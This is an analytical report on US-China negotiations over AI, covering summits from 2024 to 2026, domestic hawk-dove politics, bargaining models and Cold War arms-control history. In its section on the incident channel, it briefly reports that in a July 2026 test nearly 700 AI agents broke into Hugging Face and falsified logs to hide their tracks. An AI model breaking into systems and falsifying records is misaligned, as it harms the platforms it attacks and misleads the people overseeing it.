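# Hawks, doves and distrust in US-China negotiations on AI arms control

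## What the United States and China are negotiating about AI

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and each wants to be ahead. Their governments have discussed the technology's dangers on and off since 2024, starting with one meeting of officials in Geneva that May. In 2026 the two presidents, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, took up the talks themselves, meeting in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to hold a recurring dialogue on AI and to build a line for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but neither had publicly accepted a binding limit on what it may build or use.

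### Some terms

People disagree about these talks within each capital as well as between the two. In this report, a hawk is an official, legislator or adviser who expects the rival to exploit concessions, and so prefers pressure and advantage to negotiated limits. A dove expects the rival to reciprocate restraint often enough to make it worth the risk. Both words describe what someone expects the rival to do, which can vary by issue, so the same person can be a hawk on computer chips and a dove on nuclear weapons.

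Arms control means any agreement between rivals on restraint or transparency in military or strategically important technology, from a hotline to a treaty that caps warheads. Its mildest form is the confidence-building measure, such as an alert channel, which lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting capabilities. Limits on capabilities usually also need verification, a way for each side to check that the other is complying.

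The security dilemma underlies all of this. Steps that one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe and provoke a response. If American engineers train a model to find weaknesses in American networks so that they can repair them, Chinese planners have to assume that the model can find weaknesses in Chinese networks too. They order a similar model, which alarms the US government and speeds up the race, even if neither side wants to attack.

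Nuclear missiles, the classic subject of arms control, suited it rather well. An intercontinental missile does one job, a government owns it, and it sits in a silo that a satellite can photograph. AI is less suitable in all three respects. A model that writes software for a bank may also be able to hack into one, so limiting the dangerous use tends to limit the commercial use too. Private companies build most of the leading systems, so a government cannot promise much about them until it has power over its own firms. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that before the two governments could even warn each other of accidents, each would need rules requiring its big AI companies to report them.

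AI systems are also hard to count. A trained model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy, and outsiders can learn what it can do only by testing it. Compute, the specialised chips on which companies train and run their models, is the easiest part to count because the chips are physical and most of them are in large data centres. But counting chips gives only an idea of how much training a country could do, and reveals very little about what it has trained. Chips are also what the two governments quarrel about most. Washington first imposed export controls on advanced chips bound for China in 2022, as Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* recounts, and has widened them since. The dispute has been part of the talks since the first meeting.

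### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Officials of the Biden administration met a Chinese delegation in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, who both worked on technology policy, led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's North America department, led the Chinese side. The Americans wanted to discuss the safety of advanced systems, and they raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry, chiefly export controls. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round under Biden.

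The only agreement of that period came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise covers only the order to launch. It leaves out the systems that detect an attack or pick targets, as well as all conventional weapons. Neither government had announced any wish to let a machine make the launch decision, so the promise required little of them, and they attached no means of checking it. Both governments did include it in their written accounts of the meeting, which later events showed cannot be assumed. AFP judged in *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* that little further cooperation had followed by the spring of 2026.

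### Beijing, May 2026

Trump made a state visit to Beijing in May 2026. According to the official Chinese account of the talks on 14 May, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), Xi opened by asking whether the two countries could overcome the "Thucydides Trap", the supposed tendency of a rising power and an established one to end up at war. The official record barely mentioned technology. The Washington think tank CSIS observed in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* that neither side's readout explicitly mentioned the technology competition.

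Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC on the day of the talks that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on AI, chiefly to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". Five days later, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed the core of the agreement. *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quotes him as saying that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments.

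Bessent and Guo described different things. Bessent was concerned about proliferation. AFP noted that the American company Anthropic had just withheld a model called Mythos from public release for fear that hackers would exploit it. Guo spoke of promoting AI's development together as well as governing it, and "development" is not a neutral word for a government under export controls. The White House had recently accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology.

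### New York and Washington, September 2026

The AI dialogue promised in May began as part of the trade negotiations. On Sunday 20 September Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York for economic talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI discussion in a single closing sentence. Four days later a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry called the AI discussion the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

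The officials who negotiate tariffs now also negotiate on AI, a job that diplomats and security staff did in Geneva. This is practical because Scott Bessent and He Lifeng meet often and report to their presidents. But it also ties the AI talks to a trade relationship that could worsen for reasons unrelated to AI. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

Xi then came to Washington for a three-day summit. Each government published its own list of results afterwards, the White House late on Friday 25 September and Beijing on Saturday. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two passages on AI, which match closely. Both governments announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while the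 Chinese State Council said "in November 2026".

Washington calls the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while Beijing calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability, but Trump, who dislikes the word "artificial", uses "super intelligence" for all AI, and his administration now does the same. The White House claimed that both sides had agreed to the new term, as *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported. China's Foreign Ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", a reply quoted in full in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but it kept writing "AI". The difference is a matter of courtesy for now, but it would become substantive if the two sides ever drafted an obligation around a word that they define differently.

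Both governments left the incident channel almost undefined. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what either side would have to tell the other. Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026), a Hungarian news report, mentions that the two countries had already negotiated before the summit about notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security.

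The experts whom VOA interviewed afterwards disagreed about which incidents would prompt a call between the two governments. Triolo thought that an autonomous AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In July 2026, during a test, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide their tracks by falsifying logs. Washington would have had to consider calling Beijing about this incident under Triolo's standard, but probably not under Chan's.

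The summit also produced a promise to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two countries' militaries, according to a Chinese Foreign Ministry announcement reported by the Associated Press in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum is separate from the incident channel, and Beijing's one-page statement gave few details of either.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, formerly of the National Security Council, suspected that these modest results were near the limit of what the two countries could agree on, because China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. He still saw some use in the dialogue as a confidence-building measure.

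### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November, seven weeks after the summit, Bessent told a dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the two governments were setting up direct channels to warn each other promptly of serious incidents, according to *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also hoped to exchange standards for testing large models, according to the Chinese broadcaster's account in ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026). Neither September text covers that subject. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had explained publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

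Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the APEC summit in Shenzhen. The fullest official record is *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), a Xinhua report that China's internet regulator republished. In it, Xi calls for closer communication to prevent AI security risks and to keep AI under human control at all times. Trump names super intelligence, along with farm goods and energy, as an area for more cooperation. The two presidents also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, with no stated AI content. The report does not mention military decisions.

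The next day, Bessent went on CNBC again and said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). On its face, this goes much further than the Lima agreement, since it would cover conventional war. But VOA pointed out that no written statement released after the talks contained it.

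It is unclear how reliable Bessent's latest account is, because Beijing did not confirm it. He leads the American side of the AI dialogue, and Beijing did confirm the agreement he announced on television in May. When Trump told Fox News later that week that he and Xi would work together on sensible rules for AI, the Chinese embassy responded with Xi's general sentence about human control, according to the Reuters report in UDN's *川普稱與習近平對AI監管有共識 將合作制定安全規範*. Trump also told NBC that both leaders favoured at least some minimal limits but, when asked what that meant, said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026) in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. He has also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

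Most likely, the presidents voiced a shared sentiment and Bessent turned it into a more specific commitment than Beijing was ready to sign. Even his version leaves out the hard part, which is what a human would have to approve. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. If one approval were enough, an army could comply while its machines chose each target. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted.

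### The November round and the Miami summit

The next session of the AI dialogue should have followed within days. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, gave the date as 27 November, named He and Bessent as the two leads and again placed the preparations within the trade talks. No other outlet appears to have carried that date. On 24 November *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese business publication Caixin, still described the round as due that month and proposed that it cover what developers must do before they release a system. By 4 December no public report had appeared that the session had taken place or been cancelled. The officials may have met quietly or let the date slip, but no result is known.

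The presidents have not met again yet. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) reports that their fourth meeting of the year should take place at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and that the two countries are already disputing rare-earth supplies and the expiring trade truce.

### Talk, alerts, declarations and limits

The results so far differ a good deal in what they ask of each government.

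| Kind of result | What the two sides have agreed | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Talk | The AI dialogue, which both governments announced in September 2026 (ChinaTechNews) | Whether the November round took place |
| Alert arrangements | The incident channel; separately, a planned memorandum on military crisis communications (ABC News) | Triggers, staff and duties after an alert |
| Declarations | Human control over nuclear use (Lima, 2024); human involvement in major military actions, on Bessent's word alone (VOA) | Any means of checking; for the second, Chinese confirmation |
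| Binding limits | None known | Everything |

The restrictions that do have an effect are unilateral. Washington's newest export controls stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in third countries' data centres, and have reportedly slowed work on some Chinese models. Gulf News reported that Beijing, which denounced such measures on 4 December as a "technological iron curtain", has proposed export controls of its own on Chinese AI tools capable of hacking.

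## How domestic factions narrow what negotiators can agree

Scott Bessent and He Lifeng could settle every term between them and still have no agreement, because other people in Washington and Beijing have to accept the terms too. The political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) gave the standard account of negotiating with a foreign counterpart and with people at home in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, where he called it a two-level game.

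### Bargaining abroad and at home

Putnam splits a negotiation into two stages. At Level I the negotiators bargain with each other and reach a tentative agreement. At Level II each takes it home for ratification. Putnam uses that word for any formal or informal approval that a deal needs in order to hold, such as a Senate vote or the consent of a ministry or an army. In 1930, for example, the Japanese military had a special role in deciding whether Japan would accept the London Naval Treaty. The stages overlap in practice, since negotiators sound out opinion at home before they make an offer and drop ideas they expect to fail.

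People at home can only accept or reject an agreement, because the other country would have to approve any amended text again. Putnam calls the set of all agreements that would be accepted in a country its win-set. A deal is possible only where the two countries' win-sets overlap.

The size of a win-set, the range of agreements that could win approval at home, depends partly on the approval rule, because two thirds of a chamber are harder to win over than half. It also depends on what people think they would lose if the talks failed. An American official who is confident of staying ahead in AI loses little without an agreement and can reject all but the best terms. A colleague who fears an accident that neither country could contain will accept a wider range of terms. Hawks and doves may therefore want much the same concessions from China, probably including as much inspection as it will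 agree to, but differ over how much to risk for them.

Putnam also distinguishes two ways of breaking an agreement. In a voluntary defection, a government that could keep its word chooses not to, for example by hiding a data centre from inspectors. In an involuntary defection, the government means to keep its word but cannot. For example, an American president might promise Beijing that US companies will report serious incidents, then fail to get the necessary law through Congress. This happened in trade during the Kennedy Round of tariff talks in the 1960s, when American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price and Congress refused to approve the change.

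Inspections and penalties can discourage a government from cheating on an agreement, but they cannot help one that lacks the votes at home to carry it out. Such a government should secure approval before it signs, or promise less. But the other side often cannot tell whether a government is cheating or lacks the votes, and a government that has decided to cheat can blame its legislature.

### A worked example: inspecting data centres

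Suppose the two countries are negotiating over inspections of each other's AI data centres, and a scale from 0 to 100 measures how intrusive the inspections are. At 0, each government takes the other's word. At 100, foreign inspectors may enter any data centre and examine any model whenever they like. Washington wants a high number and Beijing wants a low one.

On an illustrative scale where higher numbers mean more intrusive inspections, Washington cannot ratify a deal below 60, because too many people there would say that China could cheat undetected. Beijing cannot ratify one above 70, because too many people there would see the inspectors as spies. That leaves deals between 60 and 70, and negotiators who split the difference would settle on 65.

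Now suppose American hawks gain influence and raise Washington's minimum to 68. The possible deals shrink to the range from 68 to 70, and the midpoint moves to 69, which improves the terms for the American side. Putnam credits this point to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that a negotiator's power often comes from a visible inability to concede. The Carter administration used the tactic in the 1970s, when the secretary of state warned the Panamanians that any treaty on the canal would have to satisfy 67 senators.

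If the hawks push the minimum to 75, however, no deal is possible. Many hawks would understandably accept that outcome, because an agreement at 65 could leave the United States worse off than no agreement if inspections at that level would miss serious cheating. But hawks who only wanted better terms would have demanded too much and lost the deal.

They can overshoot even without making an extreme demand. Suppose Beijing uses the same tactic and lowers its maximum from 70 to 62. If only one side had hardened its position, a deal would still be possible, between 60 and 62 if Washington had stayed at 60, or between 68 and 70 if Beijing had stayed at 70. But because both hardened, Washington needs at least 68 and Beijing will accept at most 62, so no deal is possible.

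Factions narrow the choice here because everyone at home wants the number to move in the same direction, but Putnam shows that division can help the negotiator when people want different things. In a legislature of 100 members, for example, 45 might accept a deal on inspections but prefer no deal to a ban on certain weapons, another 45 might accept the ban but prefer no deal to inspections, and ten might accept either. Each deal could then win 55 votes, a simple majority, so the negotiator could offer whichever the other country prefers. If 90 members accepted only inspections, the ban would be out of reach. The advantage also disappears if approval takes two thirds, because 55 votes would not be enough for either deal.

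### When neither side knows the other's limits

The example assumes that everyone knows the numbers. Real negotiators do not, and they have reason to mislead each other. Beijing, for instance, gains by claiming that its maximum is 62 when it is really 70. Negotiators are also poor at working out each other's limits. Putnam cites research by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing on international crises, which found that leaders seldom tried to assess the rival's internal politics and did "pretty miserably" when they tried.

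Not knowing the other side's limit can prevent a deal that both countries would have ratified. Suppose the American negotiators can make one final offer and believe the most Beijing can accept is equally likely to be anything from 60 to 90. An offer of 66 has an 80% chance of success and gains six points over Washington's minimum of 60, for an average gain of 4.8. An offer of 75 has only a 50% chance but gains 15 points, for an average of 7.5. No other offer does better, so they offer 75. If Beijing's real maximum is 70, it refuses, even though both governments would have accepted anything from 60 to 70.

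Doubts about whether a government will carry out a deal also narrow what negotiators can agree. A deal at 65 gives Washington five points more than its minimum. If the Americans see only an even chance that Chinese officials will let the inspectors in, their expected gain falls to 2.5 points. At the same odds, they would need a deal at 70 to bring the expected gain back to five, and 70 is already Beijing's limit. Putnam adds that a negotiator has an incentive to fake such doubts to get a better offer.

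A negotiator therefore does best by convincing the other side that the deal on the table will pass at home but that a slightly worse one will not. President Carter managed this in 1978, when West Germany wanted him to stop holding down American oil prices. He sent Senator Robert Byrd to Bonn and later explained his political problems to Chancellor Helmut Schmidt at length. Schmidt came to believe that Carter could not free prices immediately but could do so by 1981.

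### The walk in the woods

The best-known case of two negotiators going further than their governments would concerned nuclear missiles in Europe. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could hit most of Western Europe. NATO responded in December 1979 with a plan to deploy 572 American missiles there from 1983 unless talks made them unnecessary. Of these, 108 were Pershing IIs, fast and accurate ballistic missiles that Moscow feared could be used against its leadership. The other 464 were slower cruise missiles, which worried Moscow less.

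The public positions were far apart. In November 1981 President Ronald Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all of its own in that class. *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, recounts that his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, had predicted that Moscow would reject the proposal and that Washington would look good anyway. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, called the zero option a "mockery of reason" in a February 1982 letter to Willy Brandt, the former West German chancellor. He also insisted that British and French nuclear weapons must count towards the Western total. The letter is in the Wilson Center's document collection *The Euromissiles Crisis and the End of the Cold War, 1977-1987* (2009).

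Paul Nitze, the chief American negotiator in Geneva, had been a prominent critic of earlier arms agreements. In July 1982 he went for a walk outside the city with his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, and they went through four papers that Nitze had not cleared with Washington. Thomas Graham, who served on Nitze's delegation, described the terms in an interview published in *Paul Nitze and a Walk in the Woods* (2016) by ADST, an American archive of diplomats' oral histories. The United States would give up the Pershing II but deploy cruise missiles, the Soviet Union would cut its SS-20s to an equal number, and British and French weapons would not count. The deal was only a proposal, because neither man could commit his government.

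Accounts differ on what happened next in Washington. According to Graham, the Joint Chiefs of Staff favoured the package and Reagan was at first inclined towards it. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence and former protégé of Nitze, was out of town. When he returned, he had Weinberger ask for another meeting and argue against the package, and Reagan turned it down. Perle told Nitze that his trouble was being "an inveterate problem solver".

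The opposition extended beyond the two Pentagon officials whom Graham holds responsible. Richard Boverie, who handled arms control on the National Security Council staff, warned within two weeks of the walk that Nitze had gone far beyond his instructions and might have undercut the zero option. Peter Swiers of the State Department told ADST that his department also refused its support, for reasons largely unrelated to hostility to arms control. Mobile missiles are easy to hide, so inspectors would struggle to confirm that the Soviet Union had kept only the permitted number, whereas under a complete ban a single sighting would prove a violation. Swiers also worried about Schmidt, who had publicly backed the zero option at American insistence. Carter had already embarrassed Schmidt by reversing course on the neutron bomb.

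Less is known about Moscow. Time's *Playing Nuclear Poker* reported that the Kremlin also rejected the plan, probably because it hoped to keep all American missiles out by waiting. Edward Rowny, who led the parallel talks on long-range weapons, claimed in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that Moscow refused before Washington did. If he was right, the fight between Nitze and Perle made no difference to the result. But Rowny thought the plan was a mistake and Graham admired Nitze, so each man's account suits his opinion.

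No source identifies who said no. Soviet documents might settle the matter, but many remain closed. Savranskaya and Blanton note in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* that historians still have no access to the General Staff's archives. They cite a former Communist Party official who said that the defence minister and three party secretaries for the arms industry had decided on the SS-20 by themselves. If so few people controlled the missiles, Kvitsinsky would have had to persuade men with a direct stake in keeping them.

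People also disagree about whether rejecting the deal was a mistake. Graham thought it would have settled the problem in 1982 on very favourable terms. Rowny believed that the United States would never have got a satisfactory treaty without the Pershing II. The 1987 agreement gives his view some support, since the two countries agreed to destroy all their missiles in this class, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet. But Soviet negotiators had walked out in November 1983, when the first Pershing IIs arrived, and talks stopped for over a year. Savranskaya and Blanton give much of the credit for the treaty to Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985 and accepted far deeper cuts than the Americans had to make. The refusal was a risk that worked out partly through luck, because nobody in Washington could have counted on Gorbachev in 1982.

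The case supports Putnam's basic claim, since two capable negotiators found terms they could both defend and their governments did not approve them. But it is a weaker test than it looks, because the explanation is circular if the deal's failure is the only evidence that the win-sets did not overlap. Brezhnev's letter provides evidence from before the walk, because on Graham's account of the terms, the package broke Brezhnev's condition about British and French weapons. However, negotiators tend to exaggerate the conditions they state.

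Washington's limits were not fixed. Reagan's position seems to have changed within weeks, depending on who attended the meeting, and in March 1983 he offered Moscow an interim deal that fell short of the zero option. Nitze's secrecy probably also contributed. It let him draft a compromise without interference, but it meant nobody at home had agreed to defend it.

The model also has little room for allies. Knopf (1993), in *Beyond two-level games*, studied the same missile talks and concluded that the model needed a third level for allies. Swiers' concern about Schmidt is a good example of what Knopf meant. Allies and other third countries could matter in AI talks too, because Chinese companies have rented advanced chips in data centres outside China and the United States.

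### SALT II and the forms of an American commitment

Nitze's plan failed inside the executive branch. The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II), which Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979 to cap long-range missiles and bombers, got as far as the Senate. Nitze was among its leading critics. *The Nitze Scenario*, another chapter of the biography, describes how he argued that the SALT agreements had not stopped the Soviet build-up, using charts of throw-weight, the payload that each side's missiles could carry.

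The SALT II treaty was already struggling when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Carter asked the Senate in January 1980 to put it aside, and the Senate never voted on it. NATO's missile decision may have contributed to the invasion. According to the National Security Archive's *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision*, some people in Moscow felt the decision left them nothing to lose by invading.

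SALT II does not fit neatly into either kind of defection. Carter wanted the treaty but might not have found the 67 Senate votes it needed, which points to involuntary defection. But he shelved it himself, in response to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both governments then broadly observed its limits for several years, until Reagan abandoned them in 1986. An unratified agreement can evidently restrain two rivals for a time, as long as both leaders find it useful.

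An American president has three main ways to make a commitment to China, which differ in who must approve the commitment and how a successor can withdraw from it.

| Form | Who approves it | How a later president can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two thirds of the senators voting | By giving notice under the treaty's exit clause; presidents have done so without a Senate vote |
| Executive agreement | The president alone, or Congress by ordinary majorities in both houses | Usually by the president's decision, though any law that Congress passed to carry it out stays in force until repealed |
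| Political commitment | The president alone; it has no legal force | By announcing it, or simply by ignoring it |

A treaty is by far the hardest of these to obtain, but it is easier to leave than to obtain. The Senate approved the 1987 missile treaty by a large majority, and President Trump withdrew from it in 2019 on six months' notice. A political commitment is even easier to leave. Barack Obama used one for the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which Congress would probably have rejected as a treaty, and Trump abandoned it in 2018.

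The published results of the AI talks appear to be political commitments. These suit a dialogue or an alert channel, which requires little of either government and needs no vote. They would work poorly for data-centre inspections, because American companies would need a legal duty to admit the inspectors and Beijing would want some assurance that the next president would keep the arrangement. An ordinary law could create that duty and would be harder to undo than a presidential promise, but it would need a majority in both houses of Congress, which is currently divided.

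### Where the model fits China badly

Putnam drew mostly on democracies, though he insisted that ratification need not be democratic. The Soviet decision on the SS-20 suggests he was right, since a small group could dominate a question even in a one-party state. China also has officials whose consent matters, but several parts of Putnam's model work less well there.

China holds no visible vote on a deal after the bargaining ends. Its negotiators probably get much of their approval before they make an offer, so if approval failed, outsiders would see only silence or delay. When a round of talks passes without a public result, as the one due in November did, an American official cannot tell whether a Chinese ministry objected or the talks were merely postponed.

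Chinese negotiators also have a harder time proving that domestic opposition limits what they can accept. An American negotiator can point to the 67 Senate votes that a treaty needs. Putnam observes that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship are less able to claim credibly that domestic pressure rules out a deal. If Beijing's delegation says it cannot go above 62 on the inspection scale, the Americans have little to check the claim against and may assume that Xi could overrule any objectors. They may then hold out for 75 and lose a deal that was available at 70, even if the Chinese negotiators were telling the truth about some of their difficulties.

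American officials are likely to assume that any Chinese breach is deliberate. If a provincial authority or a company turned inspectors away without orders, American hawks would find it hard to believe that the leadership was not involved. Doves could not prove them wrong without knowing far more about how the Chinese government works.

Finally, the win-set may matter less in China than what the leader wants. In Putnam's model, every chief negotiator can veto a deal, even one that people at home would accept. His example is Woodrow Wilson, who in 1919 refused to let the Senate attach conditions to the Treaty of Versailles, although most senators and the main allies would have accepted them. Xi's veto probably matters more than Wilson's did, because Xi has more control over the officials who might press him to change his decision.

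## How hardliners in one capital strengthen hardliners in the other

Hawks in two countries can strengthen each other without any contact, because what officials do in one country can shrink the other's win-set. Suppose hawks in the US Commerce Department put several Chinese companies under export controls in the middle of trade talks. Officials in Beijing may not know who wanted the measure, but it hurts Chinese companies either way. Chinese doves, who had argued that Washington would hold back during the talks, now look naive. Beijing retaliates, and the American hawks cite the retaliation as proof that China was never going to cooperate.

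### A model of provocation

Baliga and Sjöström (2012), in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, worked out when a third party can deliberately start such a cycle. In their model, two leaders, A and B, each choose once, at the same time, between a hawkish action, such as building weapons or bargaining aggressively, and a dovish one. Acting hawkishly has a cost, c, which varies between leaders and is hidden from the rival. The table gives one leader's payoffs, with illustrative numbers.

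| | Rival acts hawkishly | Rival acts dovishly |
|---|---|---|
| Leader acts hawkishly | −c | 2 − c |
| Leader acts dovishly | −6 | 0 |

A leader gains 2 by taking advantage of a peaceful rival and loses 6 if an aggressive rival catches him unprepared. If c is his cost of acting hawkishly and p is the probability that his rival does so, he does better to act hawkishly whenever c is below 2 + 4p. A leader with a cost under 2 is therefore a committed hawk, and one with a cost over 6 is a committed dove. A leader in between wants to match his rival. If costs are spread evenly from 0 to 8, each leader acts hawkishly half the time. A leader with a cost of 4.5 then stays dovish, because he would turn hawkish only if p were above 62.5%.

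The model also includes a hawkish extremist in country A, who wants A's leader to act hawkishly and B's leader to stay dovish. He knows his own leader's cost but not B's leader's, and everyone knows what he wants. He can only send a public message, such as a speech or a provocative visit.

B's leader reacts to a provocation by the extremist in A because it is a sign that A's leader will turn hawkish. The extremist dislikes making B's leader more hostile, so he provokes only when doing so will tip his own leader from dove to hawk. B's leader can work this out, so he responds to a provocation by turning hawkish himself, unless he is a committed dove. With these numbers, he acts hawkishly 75% of the time. That is more than the 62.5% needed to tip A's leader, so A's leader turns hawkish too, and both leaders' fears prove justified.

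The extremist does some harm even by staying silent, because B's leader then infers that A's leader is not one of the waverers, all of whom would have stayed dovish if left alone. Overall, the extremist's presence lowers the chance that both leaders act peacefully from 25% to about 17%. Both leaders are worse off, even if they would have been hawkish anyway, because every leader prefers a dovish rival.

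The result changes if leaders have more to gain from a weak rival than to lose from an aggressive one. With the 2 and the 6 in the table swapped, a leader in the middle range backs down when he expects aggression. The hawkish extremist then gains nothing from a provocation, because making B's leader more hostile would make A's leader back down. A pacifist in country A does have influence. His message, which Baliga and Sjöström compare to a peace rally, signals that A's leader will back down. This makes B's leader more aggressive, and A's leader backs down out of fear. American hawks who complain that public pleas for restraint invite Chinese pressure are describing this case.

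The model assumes that the leaders act only once and cannot negotiate afterwards, that the extremist knows his own leader's mind perfectly, and that his message does no damage in itself. Baliga and Sjöström relax some of these assumptions and find that provocation still works if the extremist has to sacrifice something to carry it out. A second provocateur, in country B, could make peace either more or less likely. A leader who ignores a provocation may also look weak at home, as Jimmy Carter did during the Iranian hostage crisis, and this makes it harder for both sides to calm down.

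In the model, B's leader knows that the provocation came from an extremist, but knowing this doesn't protect him from its effects. After the 2008 Mumbai terrorist attack, Indian officials distinguished between Pakistan's civilian government and its intelligence agency, but tension rose anyway. Baliga and Sjöström add that provocateurs gain extra power when outsiders cannot tell their acts from those of the leadership. A government regulation is an extreme example, because it carries the authority of the state no matter which official wanted it.

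### Which case the AI race resembles

People who disagree about AI policy often disagree about whether leaders will back down from an aggressive rival or match its aggression. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2016) derives both responses from a model of bargaining. Leaders back down if a conflict would be very damaging or if moving first brings little advantage. They match the aggression only if conflict would be less damaging and moving first brings a larger advantage.

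People who believe that the first country to build far more capable AI will keep its lead should expect each side to match the other's aggression, because moving first would bring a large advantage. If an unrestrained race would instead end in disaster for both countries, as others expect, each side has reason to give way, but also to hold out in the hope that the other gives way first. Nobody has measured the advantage of moving first in AI or the harm that conflict over it would do.

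The two countries may not respond in the same way. Research on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, which Baliga and Sjöström summarise in their 2012 paper, found that Palestinian violence led to more Israeli violence, while Israeli violence had no effect on Palestinian violence or possibly deterred it.

Unlike a provocative speech, export controls also reduce China's access to compute, whatever Beijing concludes about American intentions. A hawk can accept that controls make Chinese leaders more hostile and still favour them as a way to slow Chinese AI. The model can't show whether the slowdown would justify the hostility, because its extremist only sends messages.

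### From the affiliates rule to the Busan truce

In autumn 2025 a dispute over export controls followed much of this pattern. The US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Listing a company did not automatically cover its subsidiaries, so a listed firm could buy through an unlisted subsidiary. Landon Heid, Trump's nominee to oversee export controls, publicly suggested closing the gap in April 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). His model was a Treasury rule that extends sanctions to any company at least 50% owned by a sanctioned one.

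Transport Topics' *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks* reported that by June officials had drafted such a rule and were debating how to time it without disrupting the trade talks. They had reason to worry, because Beijing had protested strongly over an earlier measure. Soon after Bessent and He Lifeng agreed a trade truce in Geneva in May, the Commerce Department had issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips violated American rules.

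The next important round took place in Madrid on 14 and 15 September. Bessent seems to have said afterwards that Washington would impose no new technology restrictions, according to *The Strange Timing and Far-Reaching Impact of the "50% Trade Blacklist Expanding Rule"*, an analysis in the technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs. Later that month Trump and Xi spoke by phone and agreed to meet in South Korea.

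On 29 September the Commerce Department issued the affiliates rule, which took effect almost at once. It extended the restrictions on listed entities to any company at least 50% owned by one or more of them. The risk consultancy Kharon estimated that the number of restricted organisations could rise from about 3,400 to tens of thousands. China's commerce ministry condemned the rule about an hour later.

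On 9 October the Chinese ministry and the customs authority announced new export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the controls covered foreign products containing as little as 0.1% Chinese rare earths, and China also adopted its own 50% ownership rule. The next day Washington announced a 100% tariff and export controls on all critical software.

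The two sides kept talking, although Beijing has suspended dialogue over other disputes. On 30 October Trump and Xi met in Busan and agreed to a truce. According to Kharon, Bessent told Fox Business that the United States would suspend the affiliates rule for a year "in return for the suspension" of China's rare-earth licensing.

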